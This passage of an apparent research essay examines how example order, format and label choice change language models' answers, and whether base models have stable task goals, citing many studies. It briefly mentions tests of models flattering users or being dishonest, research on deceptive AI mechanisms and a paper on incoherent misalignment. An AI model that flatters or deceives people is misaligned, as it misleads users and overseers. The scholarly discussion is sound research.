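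Chance variation in the scores probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement about order. For the largest GPT-2, accuracy on film reviews had a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and testing on 256 reviews accounts for a standard deviation of only about three. Squaring these to get variances shows that chance contributed less than a tenth of the total. Some of the spread came from different sets of examples, but noise this small still shouldn't hide a strong shared ranking. Chance variation better explains the disagreement about formats, where many of the pairs must have been nearly tied.

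Approximation error is a more plausible explanation. Each model's response to order could combine a part that reflects the training text, which all the models share, with errors of its own. If these two parts are unrelated and each is equally large in both models, the correlation between the models equals the shared fraction of the variance. A correlation near zero then means that most of the variance comes from each model's own errors. With 24 orders, a single correlation has a standard error of about 0.2, so one result near zero is still consistent with a shared fraction of up to about 40%. Near-zero correlations in several comparisons make such a large fraction less likely.

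Accuracy is also a poor measure for this comparison. Each model is most accurate with an order that offsets its own bias towards one label, so the ranking of orders by accuracy can differ between two models even if order shifts their log-odds in exactly the same way.

A better test would compare how each order changes the log-odds in the two models. A strong correlation between these changes would suggest that the models share an inference about order but differ in their general preference for certain labels. The models still couldn't both be perfect predictors, because perfect predictors would share the label preference too. But this result would be more compatible with approximate inference than the accuracy rankings are.

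Example order is also a problem for the rival theory that likens in-context learning to gradient descent. In their survey of such theories, Zhou and colleagues describe work showing that the two respond differently to order.

### Do examples identify the task or teach it?

If a model infers a document type, examples can help by showing what sort of document the prompt is. The model may already be able to classify film reviews and only need examples to show that each review should be followed by a label like "Positive". Alternatively, the model could learn the connection between inputs and labels from the examples, in which case wrong labels should reduce its accuracy much more.

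In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell in models including GPT-3. The examples evidently helped mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of input. This fits the idea that the examples identify a task the model already knows.

But a perfect predictor should infer that the labels are random. Suppose a prompt contains 16 reviews, and half of the labels are wrong. These labels are about 600,000 times more probable under a document type with random labels than under one whose labels are right 95% of the time. Unless randomly labelled lists are extremely rare in the training text, the predictor should give the two possible labels nearly equal probability for the next review.

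It might still answer accurately. If correctly labelled lists keep even a small posterior probability, the right label stays slightly above 50%, and a scoring program counts it as the answer. But a bias caused by unequal label counts could easily outweigh such a small advantage. To distinguish exact inference from a model that ignores the labels, researchers would need to check whether the probabilities move close to 50%, as well as whether the answers stay correct.

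Models do use the pairing of inputs and labels when the label names give no help. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", Gao and Gao found that replacing the sentence in one example with a sentence from the opposite class greatly reduced the correct label's margin. Models therefore both identify and learn tasks, and the balance depends partly on whether the label names already suggest the answer.

Correct labels don't guarantee that examples will help. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) edited film reviews to reverse their meaning and changed the labels to match. For instance, they changed "can" to "can't" in "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" and relabelled it "negative". They tested instruction-tuned models with 32 examples. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-2-7B-chat in percent.

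| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary test reviews | Edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 93.6 |
| 32 ordinary reviews | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| 32 edited reviews | 56.9 | 88.7 |

Each kind of example greatly reduced accuracy on reviews of the other kind. On reviews of their own kind, the ordinary examples raised accuracy slightly and the edited ones lowered it slightly. The model handled both kinds fairly well without examples, so it hadn't simply failed to understand the edited reviews. When the team replaced all the example reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east", accuracy on ordinary reviews was 85.6%, so the edited examples did more than make the task unclear.

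Qiu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the evidence about what kind of input to expect. Their explanation resembles inference about document types, but exact inference would need an extra assumption to produce such a large drop. A model could fit the edited examples by judging each review's whole meaning, or by reversing the sentiment of words like "wonderful". If both rules gave the correct label for all 32 examples, the examples would not change the odds between them, so a predictor that gave the first rule a higher probability at the start would still do so at the end.

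The drop makes more sense if the model misreads some negated sentences. The rule of judging a sentence's whole meaning would then seem to fail on a few examples, while the cruder rule of reversing the sentiment of individual words would fit them all, so evidence for the cruder rule would build up with each example. Something similar could happen with the ordinary reviews, where negation rarely matters and following the sentiment of individual words works well.

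The pattern varied between models. In the smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models, edited examples gave lower accuracy than ordinary ones even on edited test reviews (28.8% against 46.1% for Gemma-4, and 15.8% against 39.2% for Qwen3.5), so something besides the match between examples and test inputs must have affected accuracy. The effect of example order also varied. With 28 of the 32 examples edited, Llama-2-7B-chat was more accurate when the four unedited ones came last (70.1%) than when they came first (58.1%), while the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when they came first (92.8% against 85.2%).

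## Do larger models, longer prompts or instruction tuning remove the sensitivity?

Larger models, prompts with examples and instruction tuning are often associated with steadier answers, but none of them removes the sensitivity. Researchers who tested ten chat models in June 2026 could still change between 8.5% and 61.5% of a model's answers by rearranging the prompt. Few recent studies include base models, so much of the evidence comes from models with further training. Some of the apparent improvement is also just higher accuracy, which leaves fewer answers where the options are nearly tied and a small change can flip the result.

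### Larger models

Sensitivity should generally decline with model size whether a base model is trying to label each input or continuing a document, so such a decline can't be used to decide between the two accounts. A larger model that is trying to label inputs should make fewer mistakes because it understands them better. One that is continuing a document should also be steadier, because it gets more evidence from the test input and its predictions come closer to the best possible ones. The decline was uneven in 2021 results, where example order hardly affected the largest GPT-3 on film reviews but still mattered when the task was to recognise subjective sentences.

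Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, compared 50 open models on multiple-choice questions. Their measure concerns how combinations of words in a question contribute to the answer. They start from v, the log-odds of the correct answer, and recalculate it with different words hidden. For two words, the interaction is

I = v(both visible) − v(only the first) − v(only the second) + v(neither).

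Take the phrase "green hand", which means a beginner. In an invented example, the log-odds of "beginner" are 0 with both words hidden, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.3 with only "hand" and 2.0 with both. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0, or 1.5, which is the part that comes from the phrase rather than from either word. For a larger set of words S, the formula is

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |R|) × v(R),

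where the sum runs over every subset R of S, and |S| and |R| are the numbers of words in each. The team also calculates a second kind of interaction, for sets in which any one of the words is enough.

The researchers then change the format, for instance from "Answers:" to "ANSWERS::", and calculate the interactions again. If a strong interaction changes from a to b, its score is

|a − b| / ((|a| + |b|) / 2).

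The score is 0 if nothing changes and 2 if the interaction changes sign or disappears. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.624 to 0.608, a score of 0.03. The interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.518 to −0.059, a score of 2. A model's sensitivity is this score averaged over its strong interactions, the questions and the pairs of formats.

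The scale is harsh because an interaction that falls just below zero counts as much as one that reverses completely. In the team's case studies, most of the strong interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. But models with lower scores gave more consistent answers. The table shows results for prompts without examples on ARC's school science questions.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
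|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 1.716 | 1.691 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.628 | 1.541 |
| Llama-2 70B | 1.507 | 1.433 |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.655 | 1.473 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.575 | 1.484 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.555 | 1.499 |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.555 | 1.425 |
| OLMo 1B | 1.632 | not tested |
| OLMo 7B | 1.699 | 1.587 |
| OLMoE 7B | 1.711 | 1.723 |

Qin and colleagues conclude that sensitivity falls systematically with size, but their comparison of sizes for base models covers only the Llama-2 family, where the sensitivity score does fall steadily. In their full results, however, the Qwen3 base models barely differ between 4 and 14 billion weights, and the larger OLMo base model is more sensitive than the smaller one.

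Larger chat models aren't consistently less sensitive either. In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave eight chat models 12 differently worded prompts for each question. They measured how often one prompt in a pair led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. Three Qwen1.5 chat models were about equally sensitive, although the largest had ten times as many weights as the smallest. Llama-3 70B was the least sensitive of the eight, but the next two models had only 7 and 8 billion weights.

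### More examples

The first example in a prompt should reduce the effect of format more than later examples do, whether the model is performing the task or inferring the document type. In the first case the example shows what the task is, and in the second it shows what usually follows "Answer:". The same doesn't hold for order, because a long series of examples can form a pattern that a short one can't.

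Both groups found that sensitivity to the prompt fell most between no examples and one. The drop is probably smaller than Qin and colleagues measured. They used the two formats that had differed most without examples, and a pair chosen for its large difference will tend to differ less when tested again. Their prompts with examples also began with an instruction to reply with only a letter, which the prompts without examples lacked.

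Zhuo and colleagues' evidence is cleaner because they used the same 12 prompts throughout. On ARC, examples made the Qwen1.5 chat models less sensitive to the choice of prompt but hardly improved their accuracy, so higher accuracy can't explain the change. The larger models also gained more from extra examples than the smaller ones.

However, more examples can make order matter more. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a random order of examples with orders sorted by label, on tasks with ordered labels such as grading reviews from very negative to very positive. With five examples per label instead of one, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B changed more of its answers between the random and sorted orders. The share of changed answers was 17 points higher for one direction of sorting and 7 points higher for the other, and accuracy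 was 4.4 points lower.

A model that guessed document types perfectly could respond in a similar way. With 25 examples and five labels, sorting makes 20 of the 24 neighbouring pairs share a label, compared with about four in a random order. That is strong evidence that the document groups similar reviews together. With only one example per label, sorting can't put matching labels next to each other.

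Chung and colleagues tested tuned models with up to 128 examples and found that longer prompts usually increased the effect of example order when the examples were worked solutions, but not in classification. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders, in percentage points.

| Model | Problems | 16 solutions | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Geometry | 3.58 | 6.29 (90 solutions) |
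| Qwen2.5-14B | Geometry | 0.83 | 1.58 (90 solutions) |
| Qwen3-8B | Number theory | 0.81 | 1.42 (128 solutions) |
| Qwen3-14B | Number theory | 0.86 | 0.76 (128 solutions) |

A standard deviation calculated from five scores is typically off by about a third, so none of these increases is convincing by itself. The pattern across three of the four models suggests that order matters more as the prompt grows, but I don't think it settles the question.

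The order of worked solutions may also carry information, since textbooks build from one topic to the next. Chung and colleagues arranged the same solutions either to move smoothly between related problems or to jump abruptly. With 16 number theory solutions, Qwen3-14B scored 85.4% with the smooth order and 79.3% with the abrupt one. With 128 solutions, the gap shrank to 0.9 points. In geometry, the gap grew from 0.2 points to 2.5 with the same increase in solutions.

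Order mattered much less when the solutions were in the model's own style. With 90 geometry solutions from the dataset, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 32.8%. With 90 solutions it had written itself, all with wrong final answers, it averaged 36.1%, and the standard deviation across orders fell from 6.29 to 1.16 points. These results fit better with the idea that examples show the model what kind of text to write than with the idea that it learns the method from correct solutions.

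Training on long prompts doesn't necessarily change how a model handles order. Gao and Gao expected that training Qwen3-4B on prompts with many examples would strengthen the attention heads that counteract recency bias. After 400 training steps, disabling those heads had about the same effect as it did in a copy trained on short prompts.

### Instruction tuning

If a base model is already attempting the task, instruction tuning should make its answers steadier only by making it better at the task. But if it is continuing a document, tuning should also make its predictions depend less on punctuation, because the model learns that nearly every prompt is a request followed by a helpful reply.

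Qin and colleagues' results suggest that tuning has a real but small effect. The tuned model had the lower score in every pair except OLMoE, 14 of 15, but the average reduction was only about 5%. When the team instead compared the models' final internal states using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, the tuned model was steadier in only seven of the 15 pairs. They conclude that cosine similarity is too coarse a measure.

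Other comparisons are less favourable to tuning. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) varied the style of option labels in multiple-choice questions. Tuning raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons with the matching base model, but narrowed the gap between the best and worst styles in only five. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) found that conventional tuning often made models more sensitive to spelling errors, rewording and format changes. It made Llama-3-8B more sensitive with every training dataset. Qin and colleagues found that tuning made the same model less sensitive, with one of the larger reductions in their study. The two studies used different measures and tuning, so both results could be right.

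Wang and colleagues tested one base model, Qwen3-8B Base, and its instruction-tuned version. The table gives averages over five datasets, in percent. The last four rows show how many answers changed when the researchers rearranged the examples.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.8 | 55.6 |
| Changed: random order to ascending labels | 27.4 | 30.8 |
| Changed: random order to descending labels | 38.6 | 26.1 |
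| Changed: all examples moved after the test input | 74.1 | 54.0 |
| Changed: half the examples moved after the test input | 74.8 | 48.6 |

The base model was more accurate, and tuning had no consistent effect on sensitivity to order. The large difference is in the last two rows, where more examples follow the test input. In these prompts, the test input's "Label:" is left blank and the final example is complete, so the natural continuation is another example. Someone trying to do the task would go back and fill in the blank, but we would expect a program that continues text to behave as the base model did. This behaviour is weak evidence of whether the model can judge reviews.

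### Why the two kinds of model are hard to compare

Any single prompt is likely to suit either base models or instruction-tuned models better. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) gave both kinds the same unfinished passages to complete. This kept the comparison exact, but it may have disadvantaged the tuned models, which had been trained to answer questions. The researchers therefore retested 21 tuned models with questions in each model's own chat format. That is fairer to the tuned models, but the two kinds of model no longer get the same prompt.

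Scoring causes a similar problem. Ranking the answer letters can give a tuned model the wrong score, for the reasons given earlier. Scoring the whole reply fixes this but penalises a base model that goes on to write another question.

The models may also differ in more than their tuning. *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) points out that most studies compare released models instead of measuring one model before and after a particular kind of training. A lower sensitivity score in the released chat model therefore doesn't show which part of its training lowered it.

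### Chat models in 2026

Wang and colleagues also had ten commercial and open chat models grade 200 film reviews on a five-grade scale, with 25 examples in each prompt. They reversed the numbering of the grades, reordered the examples, or moved some or all of the examples after the test review. The table shows the percentage of answers that changed for six of the models. In the last two columns, an answer counts as changed if any of the arrangements changed it.

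| Chat model | Numbering reversed | Examples reordered | Examples moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5 | 18.0 | 32.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5 | 18.0 | 61.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0 | 10.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5 | 33.0 | 39.4 |

The team always took the most probable token and attributes every changed answer to the prompt. Some changes could still be noise from the companies' servers, since the team repeated identical prompts only with random sampling. With that sampling, DeepSeek V4 Pro changed 16% of its answers between two identical prompts and 21% when the numbering was reversed, which is not a significant difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers to both identical prompts, so noise is an unlikely explanation for its 61.5% change rate. Putting all the examples after the review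 also lowered Claude's accuracy by 26 points.

Small format changes still affect tuned models. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the colon after "Sentence" and "Label" with a space or a tab lowered accuracy by about five points. It also made the model more sensitive to example order, raising the share of answers that changed between the random and descending orders by 11 to 16 points. These effects varied a lot across datasets.

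Wording can also affect tests of a model's conduct, such as whether it is honest or flatters the user. A small experiment in mid-2026 gave 14 models up to 26 rewordings of prompts from three such tests. In the flattery test, rewording the prompt changed nearly every model's score more than repeating the original did. Results on the other two tests were less clear, and more capable models did not generally have steadier scores. With only two or three original prompts per test, the experiment can show that wording sometimes matters but not how much it matters in general.

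### When accuracy is near 100%

A model that gets almost everything right has few answers left to change for the worse. Zhuo and colleagues' measure makes this easy to calculate. If a model's average accuracy over 12 prompts is p, the chance that two of the prompts disagree can't exceed

2p(1 − p) × 12/11.

The score can be at most 0.52 at 60% accuracy and 0.10 at 95%. Zhuo and colleagues generally count a model as highly robust if its score is below 0.1, so any model with an accuracy above about 95% qualifies automatically.

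The same bias can lower one model's accuracy much more than another's, so a model can look far steadier without being less biased by the prompt. In the earlier example with two bell curves, suppose one model can reach 75% accuracy with the best cut-off, another can reach 99%, and both have accurate log-odds. If a new prompt shifts both models' log-odds by 2 nats towards "Negative", the first model's accuracy falls to about 60% and the second's only to about 98.4%.

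Measuring interactions doesn't fully avoid the problem, because Qin and colleagues divide each change by the size of the interaction. A drop of 0.5 scores 0.67 if the interaction starts at 1.0, but only 0.13 if it starts at 4.0. A model with a few relatively weak interactions can therefore look less stable than one whose interactions are all strong.

Wang and colleagues' results show how much sensitivity depends on the difficulty of the task. When they merged the five review grades into two and left out the neutral reviews, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B rose by 44 points. The share of its answers that changed fell by 17 to 49 points, depending on the rearrangement. Part of this fall is automatic because a switch from "positive" to "very positive" no longer counts as a change. The model's weights were the same throughout, so the easier task made its answers steadier.

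## Do the sensitivities show that a base model has no stable task goal?

The sensitivities show that a goal of giving correct labels does not reliably control a base model's answers to short prompts. They don't show that the model has no goals, because it could pursue correct labels badly or have another goal that these tests don't measure. The results best fit the view that a base model continues text without pursuing any goal, although it continues few-shot prompts less well than a good predictor would.

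### The argument

The argument from sensitivity to the absence of a goal has three premises:

1. A system that aims at correct labels uses the information it has, whatever the separators or the order of the examples.
2. Base models often have enough information to label an input correctly.
3. They still label many of these inputs wrongly when someone changes the separators or the order.

The conclusion is that correct labelling is not what guides them.

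Calibration is the best evidence for premise 2, because it often raises accuracy without adding information about the inputs. The experiments on order and format support premise 3.

Premise 1 is the weakest, because a model can have information without being able to use it. A thermometer that reads five degrees too low still ranks days correctly by temperature, and anyone who knows about the fault can work out the true temperature, but that correction has to come from outside the thermometer. Calibration also corrects the model's answers from outside, whereas the model has to produce its answer from a single prompt.

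The premise is safer if it covers only information the system can use. But then premise 2 needs evidence that the model could have used the information with that particular prompt. The small GPT-3 that labelled 54.3% of film reviews correctly with one order of examples labelled 93.4% correctly with another, so its weights were good enough for the task, but perhaps not with every prompt.

### A definition that researchers can test

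For a given task and set of prompt changes, a model has a stable task goal if it reaches the same outcome as reliably as its abilities allow after every change that leaves the task the same. In labelling film reviews, the outcome is the correct label, and the changes include new separators and new orders of examples.

Consistent answers alone don't show that a model has a stable task goal. A program that always prints "Positive" is perfectly consistent, but it doesn't judge the film reviews it is given. The tests must therefore include changes that call for a different answer, such as a new review or a rule that "Positive" now marks bad films. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* similarly argues that a fixed response to a stimulus looks like the pursuit of a goal only in a narrow range of contexts.

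Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model with further training. The model had to cross a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. The researchers reflected the grids, rotated them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes keep the difficulty the same, and none significantly changed the model's performance.

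This result is encouraging but weaker than the definition requires. The researchers compared each grid with its changed version and looked for an overall shift. The overall result could stay the same even if some grids became easier for the model and others harder, as it did when Gao and Gao reordered examples for a base model.

Arghal and colleagues also found that irrelevant objects could distract the model. When a grid contained a key but no door to open, the model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it, but with about 100 pairs of attempts, that gap could be due to chance.

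The phrase "as well as its abilities allow" is harder to test. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities in pursuit of a given goal:

goal-directedness = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀).

R is the model's average score, R₀ is the score from random actions, and R* is the best score the model's abilities allow. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

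We can apply the formula to the film reviews if we treat the best order's 93.4% accuracy as the limit of the small GPT-3's ability and 50% as random guessing. The model's goal-directedness is then (54.3 − 50)/(93.4 − 50), or about 0.10, with the worst order and 1, by definition, with the best. If the model's ability was the same with both orders, a score that depends this much on the order of four examples does not describe a stable goal.

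Everitt and colleagues avoid this assumption by measuring ability separately. They had chat models estimate the heights of virtual blocks from noisy measurements, which the models could repeat without limit. One measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of ten is off by about 0.25 cm. The models then had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The researchers used the errors from the first task to simulate how good the towers would be if the models measured as carefully as they had in the first task.

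Every model took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of the larger task of building a tower, and most didn't fully use their abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting property. But a low score could reflect poor planning if the model doesn't understand how the smaller task contributes to the larger one.

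Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because goals can be more or less specific. A mouse that runs towards cheese may want that piece, any piece, or simply food. Similarly, a model that labels reviews correctly only when a colon follows "answer" fails at the goal of labelling reviews correctly but fully achieves the narrower goal of labelling them correctly after a colon.

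They conclude that any score measures only how well a formal description fits a system. That is a serious problem for someone trying to discover an unknown goal. It matters less here, because the researcher names one goal in advance and chooses which changes should make no difference.

### Models as simulators

According to *Janus Simulators*, earlier writers on AI safety distinguished agents that pursue a goal without further instruction, genies that follow orders, and oracles that answer questions. The pseudonymous writer janus argued in the 2022 essay "Simulators" that GPT models are none of these. On this view, a base model has learned how text continues and can continue the words of a character with any goal without sharing that goal.

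Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested a simple version of this idea by training a small network on 10,000 artificial articles, each a list of statements by one unnamed author. A third of the authors believed the statements in set A, a third believed those in set B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Among the articles the trained network produced, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything.

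A simple classifier could identify the author from the network's internal state at the fifth token 98% of the time. This is about as accurate as possible if each token is one statement and the sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes everything will choose five statements from the same set one time in 16, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong about 2% of the time. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, 89% of its output was A statements.

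Andreas concludes that the network as a whole has no coherent beliefs but can write like an author who does. He makes a more limited claim about real language models, that they sometimes form partial representations of a writer's beliefs and aims, and that these representations affect the text that follows. He gives examples of real models contradicting themselves within a few sentences, so they infer authors much less cleanly than the small network did.

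He gives the example of a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews. They did not show it the star ratings, but a single unit in the network indicated with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive. Forcing this unit to a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews that the network wrote. The network had learned to recognise sentiment because this helps to predict the rest of a review. A base model can therefore have the information that premise 2 requires without ever having aimed to label anything.

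Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare a base model to an improvising actor who never fully settles on a part. Their example is a game of twenty questions in which a person guesses an object that a chatbot has supposedly thought of. The chatbot has not chosen an object, and only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the person gives up and asks for the answer several times from the same point in the game, the chatbot may name a different object each time. The object can vary only if tokens are drawn at random, since always taking the most probable token would give the same object whether or not the model had chosen one.

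Shanahan and colleagues say that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, although its characters can appear to have them. Their example of the game twenty questions supports the narrower claim that a model can give consistent answers without having chosen an object. A model could lack a fixed object and still have a goal.

The simulator view predicts some of the sensitivities, such as a different answer when new separators suggest a different kind of document. It doesn't predict the largest effects of order, because a good simulation of a competent reviewer would still be competent after someone shuffled the examples.

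### Could the errors be a lack of competence?

People with clear goals also make errors that depend on order. An examiner who has just read three excellent essays may mark an average one too harshly, but that wouldn't mean the examiner doesn't care about fair marks. Someone who thinks a base model has no stable task goal might reply that no conscientious examiner would fail almost everyone, whereas GPT-3 sometimes gave nearly every review the same label.

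That comparison is unfair because an examiner can notice a long run of fails and check the marking scheme, while GPT-3 had no access to its other answers when it labelled each test review. A fairer comparison is an examiner who sees four marked essays, marks a fifth and then forgets everything. If the four essays gave this examiner the wrong idea of the pass mark, almost every mark could be wrong in the same direction, so the size of the error doesn't settle whether there was a goal.

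Supporters of the simulator view use the same defence. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes base models as predictors that can simulate many characters, and AI assistants as one such character that later training has refined. Some of the assistants' mistakes seem hard to reconcile with this view, because few people would make them. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself.

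Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to simulate a knowledgeable assistant but lacked the ability to do it well. They compare it to a novel in which a character says water boils at 50°C. The novelist may want the character to be wrong or may not know the right figure, and either would be consistent with their theory. It would count against the theory only if the novelist were using the number for some other purpose, such as a coded message.

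If a lack of ability can explain a poor simulation, it can also explain poor labelling. When a base model gives the wrong label after a change of order, that label alone doesn't show whether the model is simulating a document with wrong labels, simulating a competent reviewer badly, or trying and failing to label the review.

GPT-3's high log loss with the worst order of film reviews showed that a perfect predictor would have avoided many of these errors. If failing to use available information proves that the model's goal isn't correct labelling, it also proves that its goal isn't accurate prediction. Accepting only the first conclusion requires a further reason.

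Text prediction explains base models' behaviour better than a stable task goal does because of how the models are trained, even though the sensitivities are evidence against perfect prediction as well as against a stable goal. Pretraining makes a model better at predicting ordinary text whether or not the model has any aims, although it does little to correct errors on few-shot prompts. It favours correct labels only when the document would continue with one, and it would penalise a model that kept predicting correct labels in a document full of wrong ones.

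### Could the model aim to predict well?

A base model could have a stable goal of predicting text accurately. The experiments on labels can't rule this out, because a change to the prompt can leave the labelling task the same but alter which continuation is most probable. A model that changed its answer because the evidence about the document had changed would fail a test for a stable labelling goal, even if it pursued the goal of accurate prediction perfectly.

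But predicting accurately is different from acting to make one's predictions accurate. A weather forecaster who valued accuracy for its own sake might prefer to work somewhere with predictable weather. Likewise, a model with accurate prediction as an end in itself might write text that makes the rest of the document easy to predict. Pretraining does not directly reward this, because the text is fixed in advance and the model's output never affects what it has to predict next.

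G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found little sign that base models treat their own text differently from other models' text. They measured OLMo-3 32B's entropy on both kinds of text. Entropy is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. The base version's entropy was almost the same on both, but after further training, entropy was lower on the model's own text.

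A model that steered its output towards predictable text would probably benefit from recognising that output, so the result is some evidence that base models don't steer this way. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model could steer without a measurable difference in entropy.

*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* argues that pretraining is less isolated from the model's influence than it seems. Suppose a model produces a good way of explaining a formula, and people repeat it in articles that become training text for the next model. Training then strengthens whatever calculation produced the explanation. Training on prediction alone could therefore come to favour calculations that make the world's text more like the model's output.

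This loop is plausible, but it runs from one model to the next through text that people choose to publish. It would take many rounds to produce anything like a goal, and it doesn't explain why a model changes its label when someone reorders four examples.

### Goals in the text

A base model with no goals of its own can still write about a character who has them. Marks and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. David's goal can explain the lukewarm reference without our assuming that the model wants him to get the job.

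The standard film-review prompt contains reviews and labels, but no character who cares whether the labels are right. A prompt could begin with a passage about a careful critic who checks every verdict, and then show the critic's notes. If accuracy then stayed high in every order of the examples, the prompt would have made the model a stable labeller, which it isn't with the standard prompt. Unstable answers on the standard prompt can't rule out that another prompt would do this.

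*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents that keep their plans, observations and desires in text files. At each step, a surrounding program gives the files to a language model, which works out what someone with those desires would do. Replacing one file could give the agent a different goal without changing the model's weights.

Stable behaviour would not prove that a goal belongs to the model either. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by the system's own objective. It points out that a model's output depends on its training and its input, so the same behaviour could come from an objective that someone else supplied. None of the paper's experiments could distinguish between these two sources, and it identifies no other experiment that could.

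This standard is stricter than necessary for the argument. A stable task goal requires only that the model keeps reaching the outcome. Whose goal it is becomes a question once the model behaves stably, which it often doesn't with ordinary few-shot prompts.

### Telling no goal from a goal poorly pursued

Researchers could tell the two possibilities apart by testing cases where the correct label and the likely continuation differ. The table lists three tests for a base model that can label the inputs under favourable conditions.

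| Change to the prompt | Expected if the model aims at correct labels but is bad at it | Expected if it only continues the document |
|---|---|---|
| Make the document look careless, with spelling mistakes and sloppy layout | About as many correct labels as before | More wrong labels, as in real careless documents |
| Leave the test label blank and add more solved examples after it | The model often supplies the missing label | The model adds another example |
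| Leave room for writing before the label | The model checks its answer, and accuracy rises | The model checks its answer only if similar documents do |

Qwen3-8B Base changed most of its answers when Wang and colleagues moved the examples after the test input, and most of the base models that Chan and colleagues tested completed valid and invalid arguments in the same way. Both results favour the view that base models continue the text rather than pursue a stable task goal. But neither study first checked that the models could solve the individual cases, so a lack of ability might explain part of the results.

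Telling the model that the answer matters is a less useful test, because better answers would have two possible explanations. The model might want to do well and try harder, as a person might. It might also predict better answers because carefully written documents more often contain sentences about the importance of the answer.

The pattern of errors could also help. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into bias, its tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, its inconsistency across repeated attempts:

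error = bias² + variance.

They suggest that a model pursuing the wrong goal would have high bias, while one with no consistent goal would have high variance. Their main measure is the share of the error that comes from variance. Their tests of general knowledge and science used different few-shot examples for each attempt, so sensitivity to examples adds to the variance. Each attempt also used a new random seed, so the results don't show how much of the variance came from the examples.

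This share can be misleading. In the earlier example, the model gives the correct label 80% with one order and 40% with another, for an average log loss of 0.57. To find the bias, we average the log-probabilities and rescale them, which gives the correct label 62% and a log loss of 0.48. The remaining 0.09 is variance, only 16% of the error. By this measure the model's errors are mostly consistent, even though its answer changes with the order.

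Experimenters who use only one example order can mistake its effect for a goal. If that order leads a model to call every film bad, the consistent errors make it look as though the model has the goal of answering "Negative". Reversing the examples might lead it to call every film good. Consistent errors are evidence of a goal only if they persist when the irrelevant parts of the prompt change.

The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that variance in errors is weak evidence about goals. A very capable model could pursue a goal effectively even if its tiny errors were almost all variance. A broken model that always gave the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. A co-author of the paper agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". I think the objection is right, and it applies equally to inferring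 from order effects alone that a model has no goal.

One of Hägele and colleagues' experiments shows what pursuing a goal poorly might look like. They trained transformers to predict the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The models learned only by predicting text, but the steps they generated also moved towards the lowest point. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

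All the training text in that experiment came from a program with one goal, so predicting the text and pursuing the goal required the same output. Ordinary training text comes from many writers with conflicting goals. Prediction can therefore produce behaviour that looks goal-directed, but we shouldn't expect the goal to be the same in every prompt.

### From single labels to long tasks

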